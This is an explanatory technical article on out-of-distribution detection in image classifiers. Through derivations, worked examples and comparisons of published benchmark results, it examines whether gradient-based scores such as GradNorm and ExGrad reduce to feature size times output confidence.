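# Do Gradient-Based Out-of-Distribution Scores Reduce to Feature Norms and Output Confidence?

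## What an out-of-distribution score is and what is claimed about gradients

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a trained classifier that belong to none of the classes it learned. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also put a photograph of a house number into one of the ten, often with high confidence. An OOD detector flags such inputs so that a person can look at them or the system can decline to answer. Researchers call inputs that resemble the training data in-distribution (ID).

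Many detectors are post hoc scores, which are numbers computed from a trained classifier without retraining it. Since 2020 several of them have used gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust a network's weights. Researchers disagree about whether those gradients add anything to what the network computes when it classifies an image.

### From an image to a score

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An image passes through many layers, and the last hidden layer turns it into a vector of activations, the features $h$. One final linear layer, with weights $W$ and biases $b$, converts the features into ten numbers, the logits $f = W^\top h + b$, one for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives ten positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the predicted distribution $p$:

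$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1; a larger value flattens the distribution.

A detector computes one number $S(x)$ for the input $x$. By convention, a higher score means a more familiar input, so the detector accepts $x$ as familiar if $S(x)$ is at least some threshold $\gamma$. Practitioners usually set $\gamma$ so that 95% of ID images pass, which requires no OOD images.

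The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest entry of $p$, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed as a baseline. With three classes and logits (5, 2, 1), the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the MSP is 0.94. The MSP can be badly wrong as a measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. It still worked fairly well as a detection score, because detection depends only on the ordering and real digits usually got a higher MSP than the noise did.

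The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It skips the division in the softmax and takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, $T \log \sum_j e^{f_j/T}$. For the logits (5, 2, 1) it equals 5.07. Now subtract 3 from every logit, to get (2, −1, −2). The softmax probabilities do not change at all, and neither does the MSP, but the energy score drops to 2.07. So the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Liu and colleagues show a real case from a CIFAR-10 classifier: a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. (They define energy with the opposite sign and negate it for detection, which has caused some confusion since.)

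### Measuring a detector

Nearly every paper on the subject reports two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

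FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. For example, if the threshold accepts 95 of 100 ID images and 60 of 200 OOD images, FPR95 is 30%.

Both figures depend only on how a score ranks the inputs, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change them. Multiplying each score by a quantity that varies between inputs can change them a lot. Reversing a score's sign turns an AUROC of 90% into 10%, so anyone proposing a score has to know in advance whether familiar inputs make it large or small. This was the first point of disagreement about gradients.

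### The two test suites

The larger suite dates from 2021, when Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, argued that results on small image sets do not carry over to classifiers with many classes. They trained the same kind of network on subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that the FPR95 of the MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. Their suite takes ImageNet-1k, the version with 1,000 classes, as ID, and draws OOD images from four other collections:

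- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs from 110 plant classes that ImageNet-1k lacks.
- SUN: 10,000 images of 50 nature-related scenes, such as forests and icebergs.
- Places: 10,000 images from 50 further scene categories.
- Textures: all 5,640 images of a collection of surface patterns.

The standard network for this suite is a ResNetv2-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1k and released by Google. Huang and Li report that the MSP has an AUROC of 87.59% and an FPR95 of 63.69% on iNaturalist. The MSP therefore ranks most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images correctly but still accepts almost two thirds of the unfamiliar plants.

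Some of the suite's OOD images contain objects from ImageNet classes, which matters when two detectors have similar scores. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of several OOD sets and found such objects in 59.5% of the Places sample, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist. Their table leaves out SUN, but Huang and Li describe its concepts as similar to those of Places, so it probably has the same problem. The Places category "hayfield", for example, overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay", so a detector that recognises the hay and accepts the picture as in-distribution gets a false positive.

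A perfect detector would accept about 95% of the Places images that contain ImageNet objects, so its FPR95 would be near 57%. The detector that Huang and Li proposed scored lower, at 49.54%, which it could do only by rejecting many images that do show ImageNet objects. Small differences on Places are therefore weak evidence of which detector is better. iNaturalist is by far the cleanest of the four sets.

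Newer test suites are cleaner and harder. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that, on close inspection, show none of the 1,000 classes. Every pairing of classifier and detector they tried had an FPR95 of at least 51%. The 21 post hoc detectors they tested on ordinary classifiers did not include GradNorm, the best-known gradient score.

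The smaller suite comes from *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022). It uses three image sets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from photographs) and CIFAR-10. Each set serves as ID with each of the other two as OOD, which makes six pairs, and each set contributes 10,000 test images. MNIST and SVHN both contain the digits 0 to 9, so the two pairs that combine them differ in image style but not in class. Most of this literature uses a stricter definition of OOD that requires the classes to differ, and those two pairs would not meet it.

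### The dispute over gradients

During training, a loss measures how far the predicted distribution is from the correct label. Backpropagation, working from the last layer to the first, computes how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. These derivatives make up the gradient, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The same computation can be done after training for a single new image, but that image has no label, so any method that does this has to supply an artificial one.

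Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, started from the fact that a larger gradient means a larger update during training. A converged network should need little updating for images like those it was trained on. They expected an unfamiliar image to produce a larger gradient because the network lacks the features to represent it. For the artificial label, they marked all classes as correct at once. They measured the squared size of the gradient separately for each set of weights and trained a small second network on these numbers to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

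With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the detector reached an AUROC of 99.84%, against 88.30% for the MSP. The detector was a second network trained on gradients from SVHN images, which makes this comparison less impressive. The result also doesn't show whether gradients are larger or smaller for OOD images, because a trained detector can exploit either difference. The evidence that they are larger comes from a separate plot, in which a network trained on MNIST had smaller average gradients for MNIST than for four other image sets. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) continues the approach, keeping both the artificial label and the squared norms.

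A year later, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) predicted the opposite. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the uniform distribution and the predicted one. This differs from Lee and AlRegib's loss only by a constant if the class probabilities come from a softmax. The difference is not constant if a sigmoid is applied to each logit separately, as is usual with binary cross-entropy, the loss that Lee and AlRegib name. Huang, Geng and Li's argument starts from the prediction. A familiar image gets a prediction concentrated on one class, far from uniform, so the gradient that would push it towards uniform is large. An unfamiliar image gets a flatter prediction and a smaller gradient.

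Their score, GradNorm, is the sum of the absolute values of this gradient over the weights of the last layer. It needs no second network and no OOD examples. On the ImageNet suite, Huang and colleagues reported an average FPR95 16.33 percentage points below that of the energy score, the best of the output-based scores they compared. They argued that earlier detectors, which used a network's outputs or features, had neglected a separate source of useful information in "gradient space". But the same paper shows that GradNorm equals the size of the features times a measure of how far the prediction is from uniform. Both sides of the later argument agree on that identity. Huang and colleagues thought it explained why gradients work so well, since the product combines information from the features and the outputs.

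Igoe and colleagues took the same identity to suggest that the gradients were unnecessary. If GradNorm equals a feature size times an output confidence, one can compute both factors from the forward pass, the ordinary computation that classifies the image. They did this, tried other ways of combining the two, and concluded that the method's strength came "solely" from fusing them. They also disputed Lee and AlRegib's missing-features explanation. Their conclusion is narrower than their title. They allow that gradients may contain useful information for OOD detection, but argue that any such information the existing methods had extracted was available more easily by other means.

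Some disagreement about direction remains. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) states, in an appendix describing its baselines, that OOD samples tend to produce larger gradient norms under GradNorm, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues claimed and measured.

### Three senses of "reduces to"

The claim that a gradient score "reduces to" feature size and output confidence can mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

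**Algebraic reduction** means that the score equals a formula in $h$ and $p$. A derivation can prove this, and the result can be checked numerically by computing both sides for a few images. Each claim is about a particular loss, norm and set of weights, so a proof for the last layer under one norm does not show that the reduction holds for another layer.

**Informational reduction** means that one can compute the score from $h$, so the score contains no information that $h$ lacks. For a fixed network, this follows from the algebraic claim, because $h$ determines the logits and the logits determine $p$. It can also hold when nobody has found a simple formula. Two inputs with identical features but different scores would refute it for a given score. Such inputs could exist for gradients of earlier layers, which depend on activations that later layers have transformed.

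Gradient scores can still be useful even if informational reduction holds. The MSP and the energy score are also functions of $h$, and $h$ is useful even though it contains no information that isn't already in the pixels. A good score has to turn the information into a single number that ranks inputs well, and a gradient could be a good way to do that. Informational reduction does rule out the stronger reading of "gradient space", in which the last-layer gradient is a separate source of evidence.

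**Practical reduction** means that a gradient-free score detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as the gradient score does. Where the algebraic claim holds, this is trivially true, because computing the formula directly gives the same ranking, and so the same AUROC, without a backward pass. The disputed claim is that some other forward-pass score, such as the energy score multiplied by the size of the features, matches or beats the gradient score. Only experiments that compare the scores on the same networks and images can settle this.

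Comparisons of these scores also have to cover more than one network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors across architectures and training methods, and used rank tests to find groups of detectors that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The top group varied with the geometry of the features. Gradient-based scores did relatively better in networks whose features cluster less tightly by class. A tie or a win on one ResNet is therefore weak evidence for either side, and the ImageNet comparison that started this dispute rests mainly on one ResNet, with a DenseNet as a second check.

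## Why the last-layer gradient norm splits into two factors

The GradNorm identity comes from applying the chain rule to the last linear layer. The calculation goes from the loss through the logits to that layer's weights, so the earlier layers affect the result only through the features $h$.

### The derivation

GradNorm's loss is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $C$ classes probability $1/C$, and the predicted distribution $p$:

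$$D = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k - \log C$$

Replacing $p_k$ with its softmax formula leaves an expression in the logits alone:

$$D = -\frac{1}{CT}\sum_k f_k + \log\sum_k e^{f_k/T} - \log C$$

Suppose one logit, $f_j$, rises slightly. The first term falls at the rate $1/(CT)$. The second term rises at the rate $p_j/T$, because the derivative of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softmax probability. The last term is constant. Adding the rates gives

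$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_j} = \frac{1}{T}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

These $C$ numbers are the backpropagated error. A class's error is positive if its predicted probability is above $1/C$ and negative if it is below, and the errors sum to zero. If the prediction is uniform, every error is zero, and so is the gradient of every weight in the network.

The weight $W_{ij}$ connects feature $i$ to class $j$. Raising it by a small amount raises the logit $f_j$ by $h_i$ times that amount and leaves the other logits alone. So its gradient is the feature times the error:

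$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{1}{T}\, h_i \left(p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

The whole gradient is a table with one row per feature and one column per class, in which each entry is a row number times a column number. Mathematicians call such a table an outer product. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of all the entries, and because each entry is a product of this kind, the double sum separates:

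$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_j |h_i|\left|p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right| = \frac{1}{T}\underbrace{\left(\sum_i |h_i|\right)}_{U}\underbrace{\left(\sum_j \left|p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right|\right)}_{V}$$

The feature factor $U$ is the L1 norm of $h$, and the output factor $V$ measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Huang and colleagues use a $V$ that is $C$ times larger and put $1/(CT)$ in front of the product. Igoe and colleagues halve $V$, which makes it the total variation distance from uniform, and put $2/T$ in front. These choices don't affect detection because the constant is the same for every image.

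The gradient with respect to the bias $b$ is the error itself, as if the layer had one more feature that always equals 1, so including the bias changes the score to $(U+1)V/T$. This can reorder images if $U$ is small, but hardly matters if $U$ is in the hundreds. Huang and colleagues used only the weights.

The formula also replaces a very long sum with two short ones. The ResNetv2-101 in the ImageNet suite has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the last-layer gradient has 2,048,000 entries. The formula gets their sum from one sum over 2,048 numbers and another over 1,000, all of which the network has already computed to classify the image.

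### A worked example

Take a classifier with four classes and four features, at $T = 1$. An image has features $h = (1, 0, 2, 1)$ and prediction $p = (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)$. Subtracting $1/4$ from each probability gives the errors $(0.6, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2)$, and the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.2 & -0.2 & -0.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.2 & -0.4 & -0.4 & -0.4 \\ 0.6 & -0.2 & -0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

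The absolute values in the four rows sum to 1.2, 0, 2.4 and 1.2, for a total of 4.8. The formula gives the same total, $UV = 4 \times 1.2 = 4.8$.

Now add two more images. Assume, for the example, that unfamiliar images have smaller features.

| Image | $h$ | $U$ | $p$ | $V$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, confident | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 4 | (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Unfamiliar, confident | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
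| Familiar, hesitant | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The MSP cannot separate the two confident images, since both have a top probability of 0.85, whereas GradNorm scores the familiar one much higher. But GradNorm also scores the hesitant familiar image below the unfamiliar one, because its features are only twice as large while its output factor is four times smaller.

Ranking images by $UV$ is equivalent to ranking them by $\log U + \log V$, so in any network a given percentage change in one factor has the same effect as an equal percentage change in the other. The order therefore depends mostly on whichever factor has more relative variation across images. The output factor $V$ is at most $2(1 - 1/C)$, which is 1.998 for 1,000 classes. Among images that the network classifies with near certainty, $V$ is almost constant because it is close to this maximum, so $U$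 determines their order.

### Changing the norm

The separation does not depend on the L1 norm. For any exponent $q$, the entrywise norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power $q$, adds the results and takes the $q$-th root. Each entry is still a product, so

$$\left\|\frac{\partial D}{\partial W}\right\|_q = \frac{1}{T}\,\|h\|_q\,\left\|p - \tfrac{1}{C}\right\|_q$$

As $q$ goes to infinity, the norm approaches the largest absolute entry, which is the largest absolute activation times the largest absolute error. If the top softmax probability (MSP) is at least $2/C$, the largest absolute error is $\text{MSP} - 1/C$, so the L-infinity version of GradNorm is the largest absolute activation times $(\text{MSP} - 1/C)$.

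In the example, the familiar confident image scores 4.8 under L1, 1.70 under L2 and 1.2 under L-infinity. The unfamiliar one scores 2.4, 1.39 and 1.2. The gap is smaller under L2 than under L1, and it disappears under L-infinity because the two images have the same largest activation.

Huang and colleagues compared ten norms on the ImageNet suite. These are five of them, with all figures in percent:

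| Norm | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | iNaturalist FPR95 | Textures FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.3 | 56.54 | 83.62 | 60.30 | 53.21 |
| L0.8 | 55.80 | 84.84 | 66.25 | 33.40 |
| L1 | 54.70 | 86.31 | 50.03 | 61.42 |
| L2 | 76.83 | 79.00 | 65.88 | 85.20 |
| L-infinity | 83.56 | 74.27 | 76.42 | 88.40 |

The L1 norm has the best averages, and switching to L2 raises FPR95 by 22 points. L1's average advantage over exponents below 1 is much smaller, and the results differ widely between image sets. On Textures, L0.8 accepts 33.40% of the OOD images, compared with 61.42% for L1, but on iNaturalist it accepts 16 points more than L1.

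Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 does best because it takes information equally from all dimensions of the gradient, whereas higher exponents give more weight to the largest entries. Because the norm factorises, the exponent acts separately on the features and on the classes, which makes their suggestion more specific.

The norm's exponent determines how much each class contributes to the sum. When the network is certain of one class out of 1,000, the predicted class has an error of 0.999 and each of the others has an error of −0.001. Under L1, the predicted class contributes half of the sum and the other 999 together contribute the rest. Under L2, the predicted class contributes 99.9% of the sum of squares. With an exponent of 0.5, the 999 unlikely classes contribute about 97%.

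The same exponent also changes how much a few large activations count in the feature factor. Both changes happen at once, so the comparison cannot show which caused the drop from L1 to L2. Igoe and colleagues pointed out this limitation and varied the norm of $h$ alone.

### Changing the temperature

Temperature affects the ranking of images only through the output factor $V$, because the temperature inside the softmax changes $p$ and therefore $V$. The $1/T$ in front of the product is the same for every image, so it cannot change the ranking. The formula simplifies as $T$ approaches zero or infinity.

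As $T$ falls towards 0, the softmax puts all its probability on the largest logit, however small its lead. Every image then has the same output factor, $2(1 - 1/C)$, so the images are ranked by $U$ alone.

In the worked example, the scores at $T = 0.1$, leaving out the common factor $1/T$, are 6.0 for the familiar confident image, 3.0 for the unfamiliar one and 5.98 for the hesitant one. The hesitant image, previously last, is now nearly tied for first.

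As $T$ grows, $e^{f_k/T}$ approaches $1 + f_k/T$. Writing $\bar f$ for the mean logit, this gives

$$p_k \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{f_k - \bar f}{T}\right), \qquad V \approx \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{C}\sum_k |f_k - \bar f|$$

At high temperature, the output factor becomes the average distance of the logits from their mean, divided by $T$, so GradNorm ranks images by the size of the features times the spread of the logits.

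Huang and colleagues tested fifteen temperatures, and separately tested $U$ as a score of its own, which allows a check of the low-temperature limit (figures in percent):

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | SUN AUROC | Textures AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ alone | 71.00 | 74.65 | 78.74 | 72.77 |
| GradNorm, $T = 0.0625$ | 70.95 | 74.74 | 78.80 | 72.84 |
| GradNorm, $T = 1$ | 54.70 | 86.31 | 89.03 | 81.07 |
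| GradNorm, $T = 2$ | 55.19 | 86.13 | 91.67 | 77.98 |
| GradNorm, $T = 64$ | 70.56 | 76.95 | 86.28 | 65.48 |
| GradNorm, $T = 1024$ | 70.87 | 76.75 | 86.09 | 65.27 |

At $T = 0.0625$ the results are within about a tenth of a point of those of $U$ alone, for the averages and for both image sets shown. The remaining difference presumably comes from images whose two largest logits are nearly tied, for which even this temperature is too high.

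The high-temperature limit is harder to check because Huang and colleagues did not test the spread of the logits by itself. But their average AUROC levels off as the formula predicts, changing by only 0.2 points between $T = 64$ and $T = 1024$.

That stability counts against their explanation of the decline, which is that $V$ approaches 0 at high temperature and so makes ID and OOD images harder to distinguish. Shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change either figure. If the shrinking were the cause, the AUROC would keep falling towards 50% as $T$ rose, but it levels off near 77%.

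A likelier cause is the change in what $V$ measures. With 1,000 classes, the predicted class contributes only one of the thousand terms in the average distance from the mean, so a strong preference for that class has little effect on $V$ compared with the scatter of the other 999 logits.

The case for $T = 1$ is also weaker than it looks, because its averages are barely better than those at $T = 2$. Setting $T = 2$ gives better results on SUN and Places and worse results on iNaturalist and Textures. The advantage of $T = 1$ is that it needs no tuning.

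### Whether the gradient holds information that the features lack

Once training ends, $W$ and $b$ are fixed, so $h$ determines $p$, and $h$ and $p$ together determine every entry of the last-layer gradient. Two images with identical features therefore have identical last-layer gradients, so a detector that uses only those gradients cannot distinguish them.

The argument applies to any norm, not only L1, as well as to the gradient's direction and to a second network trained on all two million gradient entries. It also applies to other losses, provided the artificial label is either fixed in advance or derived from the prediction.

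$U$ and $V$ both depend on $h$, so they are not independent, although neither determines the other. Ignoring the bias, doubling $h$ doubles every logit, which makes the softmax more peaked. Larger features therefore raise $U$ directly and also tend to raise $V$. In the worked example, with no bias, halving the first image's features halves $U$ to 2 and also lowers the top probability from 0.85 to 0.58. The score falls from 4.8 to 1.32, well below the 2.4 that halving $U$ alone would give.

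The argument does not show whether GradNorm is a good summary of the features. One could train a network to find a good summary if examples of the future OOD images were available, but a post hoc score usually has to work without them.

Any single score loses some information. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that if many different inputs share the same score value, there are distributions that differ from the training distribution and from each other but produce the same distribution of scores. A detector that uses only that score cannot distinguish them. For example, GradNorm gives 2.4 both to an image with $U = 4$ and $V = 0.6$ and to one with $U = 2$ and $V = 1.2$, although the two factors viewed separately would show the difference.

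Their experiments suggest that the loss of information can be large. They trained a small network to identify the kind of shift behind an image, such as occlusion by black pixels or a different image collection, from the detection scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The network was right 52.85% of the time when given the best single score and 70.84% when given the scores of all ten baseline detectors. GradNorm was not among the ten, and identifying the kind of shift is harder than detecting it, so these numbers do not carry over directly to GradNorm. Still, the result shows that several scores computed from one classifier can hold much more information than any one of them.

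The proof applies to GradNorm and to every gradient-free score alike, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

### Gradients that lack the feature factor

The feature factor appears because GradNorm differentiates with respect to the weights. Differentiating the same loss with respect to the features gives something else:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j W_{ij}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

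The feature gradient depends on $h$ only through $p$. The two confident images in the worked example have the same $p$, so their feature gradients are identical, but their weight gradients differ by a factor of two.

If the network is completely certain of a class, the feature gradient is that class's weight vector minus the average of all thousand class weight vectors. Every image that the network labels "hay" with complete certainty therefore gets the same score, whether it comes from ImageNet or from the hayfields in Places.

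The gradient with respect to the input pixels also lacks the factor $U$. It depends on how the earlier layers respond to each pixel as well, so the informational argument does not apply to it.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* describes GradNorm as the size of the gradient of an unspecified loss with respect to the penultimate-layer features, with OOD images producing the larger values. Huang and colleagues defined a different quantity. The direction may be reversed because the loss uses a different label. If the loss treats the predicted class as correct, the error shrinks as confidence grows, so less confident predictions produce larger gradients.

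A wrong description does not prove that the code was wrong. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports an average AUROC for GradNorm of 57.26% on uncorrupted ImageNet images and 43.62% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Huang and colleagues reported 86.31% and 81.72%. A reversed sign cannot explain the gap, because correcting it would give 42.74% and 56.38%, still far below Huang and colleagues' results. The two groups also used different networks and partly different OOD images, so these figures don't show how much the definition contributed to the gap.

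Other papers keep to the original definition. *DAVIS* (2026) and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier both take the norm of the KL gradient, typically the L1 norm over the last layer's weights, and expect larger values for ID images. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) refers to gradients of the log-likelihood, which is correct only if one averages the log-probability over all $C$ labels, because that average equals the negative KL divergence up to an additive constant. The log-likelihood of a single label has a different gradient.

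The original definition does not apply to CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes and has no final linear layer to differentiate. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) instead differentiates with respect to learnable prompts, the adjustable part of those descriptions, and finds larger gradients for images of unknown classes. The paper presents this as the opposite of the GradNorm result. The findings are compatible because prompts do not multiply the image features as last-layer weights do, so the identity does not cover them.

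Software can also depart from the definition. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl* implements GradNorm in pytorch-ood, an open-source library of OOD detectors, and carries a badge marking it as AI-coded. Its documentation correctly gives the error as the softmax probability minus $1/C$, but the code applies binary cross-entropy to the softmax probabilities. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds a term for the "no" answers.

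On the last layer, the library's score would still be $U$ times an output factor, but the factor would differ from GradNorm's. In the worked example, it is 2.27 instead of 1.2 for the confident prediction and 0.45 instead of 0.3 for the hesitant one, so the ratio between the two predictions rises from 4 to about 5. A hesitant image with features 4.5 times as large as the confident one's would score higher than it under GradNorm but lower under the library's version.

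The code also adds up the gradients of all the network's parameters unless the user selects the last layer. A benchmark that uses the default settings therefore tests a score that does not equal $UV/T$.

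## The output factor and the choice of label

GradNorm's loss compares the prediction with a uniform label, and other gradient scores use other labels. One can write any label as a distribution $q$ over the classes, with its weight on one class or spread over several. The cross-entropy loss for that label is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, and its derivative with respect to the logit $f_j$ is $(p_j - q_j)/T$. The step from the logits to the weights is the same as for GradNorm, so the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is

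$$\frac{1}{T}\, U \sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

The feature factor $U$ is the same for every label. The output factor is the distance between the prediction and the label. A confident prediction is far from a uniform label but close to the label for the predicted class, so the label determines whether confidence makes the gradient large or small.

### A uniform label

With $q_k = 1/C$, the output factor is GradNorm's $V$. Half of $V$ is the total variation distance between the prediction and the uniform distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any group of classes. The difference is largest for the group of all classes with a predicted probability above $1/C$. For the prediction (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), this group contains only the first class, so the distance is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6 and $V$ is 1.2.

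Whenever the top class is the only one above $1/C$,

$$V = 2\left(\max_k p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

In that case $V$ is the MSP rescaled, and the two rank images identically. With ten classes, this is certain once the MSP reaches 0.9, because the other nine classes then share at most 0.1 and none can exceed it. With 1,000 classes, it is certain only once the MSP reaches 0.999. Any class with a probability above 0.001 counts, and a low-confidence prediction can easily have dozens of such classes.

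Two predictions over 1,000 classes can have the same MSP but very different values of $V$. If the top probability is 0.4 and the remaining 0.6 is divided equally among 20 classes, $V = 1.958$, close to the maximum of 1.998. If the 0.6 is divided equally among all 999 other classes, $V = 0.798$. $V$ is therefore almost as high when the probability is spread over a few similar classes, such as breeds of dog, as when it is all on one class.

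The difference shows up in detection results. When Igoe and colleagues used each as a score on its own, $V$ averaged 93.5% AUROC on their small suite and the MSP averaged 93.2%. On the ImageNet suite the figures were 81.6% and 79.2%, and on SUN, where the gap was widest, they were 83.0% and 78.2%.

### The predicted class as the label

One can also take the predicted class as the label, in place of the correct class that training uses, so that $q$ is 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. The top class then has an error of $\max_k p_k - 1$, every other class has an error equal to its probability, and the absolute errors add up to

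$$2\left(1 - \max_k p_k\right)$$

This output factor falls as confidence rises. On familiar images, $U$ tends to be large and the output factor small. Their product is therefore smaller for a familiar image than for an unfamiliar one only if the output factor shrinks by a larger proportion than $U$ grows.

Huang and colleagues compared using the predicted class as the label with using the uniform label on the ImageNet suite. Gradients of the loss for the predicted class were smaller on ID images than on OOD images, as they expected, because training minimises this loss. But the two distributions overlapped heavily. After they reversed the sign so that ID images scored higher, the FPR95 on SUN was about 95%, which is 48.35 points worse than GradNorm's 46.48% and about what random scores would give.

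They concluded that a detector should measure uncertainty across all the labels. The factorisation points to another cause for part of the gap. With its sign reversed, the output factor $2(1 - \max_k p_k)$ ranks images exactly as the MSP does. The MSP also uses only one class, yet its FPR95 on SUN was 79.98% with the same network. So about 15 of the 48 points come from multiplying $U$ by the reverse of the MSP's ranking. The other 33 or so are the difference between the MSP and GradNorm, which has a better output factor and a feature factor that helps.

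### Labels drawn from the prediction

Igoe and colleagues proposed a score that avoids choosing a single label. ExGrad computes the size of the gradient for each possible label and averages the sizes, weighting each label by its predicted probability. For the label $k$, the calculation for the predicted class carries over and gives an L1 norm of $2U(1 - p_k)/T$. The average is

$$S_{\text{ExGrad}} = \sum_k p_k \cdot \frac{2}{T}\,U(1 - p_k) = \frac{2}{T}\,U \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)$$

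Igoe and colleagues interpret the sum as a total variance, because whether the image belongs to class $k$ is a yes-or-no variable with variance $p_k(1 - p_k)$. The sum is zero for a certain prediction and reaches its maximum, $1 - 1/C$, for a uniform one.

The same sum belongs to a family of entropies that Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, use for detection without any gradients. Their entropies have the form $\sum_k p_k^\gamma(1 - p_k)^\gamma$, and ExGrad's sum is the case $\gamma = 1$. They show that the negative of such an entropy measures a distance from the uniform distribution. For $\gamma = 1$ the relation is simple:

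$$\sum_k p_k(1 - p_k) = 1 - \frac{1}{C} - \sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right)^2$$

GradNorm and ExGrad therefore both measure how far the prediction is from uniform, GradNorm with absolute differences and ExGrad with squared ones. The important difference is that GradNorm multiplies $U$ by its distance, whereas ExGrad multiplies $U$ by a constant minus its distance, so ExGrad has the same conflict as the score for the predicted class. For confident predictions, ExGrad is nearly proportional to that score, because the sum in ExGrad is then close to $2(1 - \max_k p_k)$.

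The three images from the earlier worked example show the effect. A high GradNorm score means the image is familiar, while a high score in either of the last two columns means it is unfamiliar.

| Image | $U$ | GradNorm | Predicted-class label | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, confident | 4 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Unfamiliar, confident | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Familiar, hesitant | 4 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.76 |

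GradNorm ranks the unfamiliar image incorrectly only relative to the hesitant one. ExGrad and the predicted-class score both rank the unfamiliar image as the most familiar of the three, because its features are small.

### Squared norms and the Fisher information

One can also average the squared L2 norm instead of the L1 norm. For the label $k$, the squared errors add up to $(1 - p_k)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} p_j^2$, which equals $1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2$. Averaging over $p$ gives $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, which is ExGrad's sum again:

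$$\sum_k p_k \left\|\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial W}\right\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\,\|h\|_2^2 \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)$$

The left side of the formula above is the trace of the last-layer Fisher information matrix for one image. The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive a model's predicted distribution is to small changes in its weights. For a softmax classifier, *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives each entry as the product of two derivatives of the log-probability, averaged over labels drawn from the model's own prediction. The diagonal entries are averaged squares, so their sum, the trace, is the average squared gradient norm.

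This gives the score a clear meaning, but the conflict remains. The prediction is sensitive to the weights if the features are large or if the prediction is uncertain. Familiar images tend to have large features, while unfamiliar images tend to get uncertain predictions.

Igoe and colleagues tested these and other variants on the six pairs in their small suite. The table below gives average AUROCs for gradients of the last layer alone, along with the formula each score reduces to at $T = 1$. The third column shows how the output factor changes as the prediction becomes more confident.

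| Score | Formula | Output factor | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
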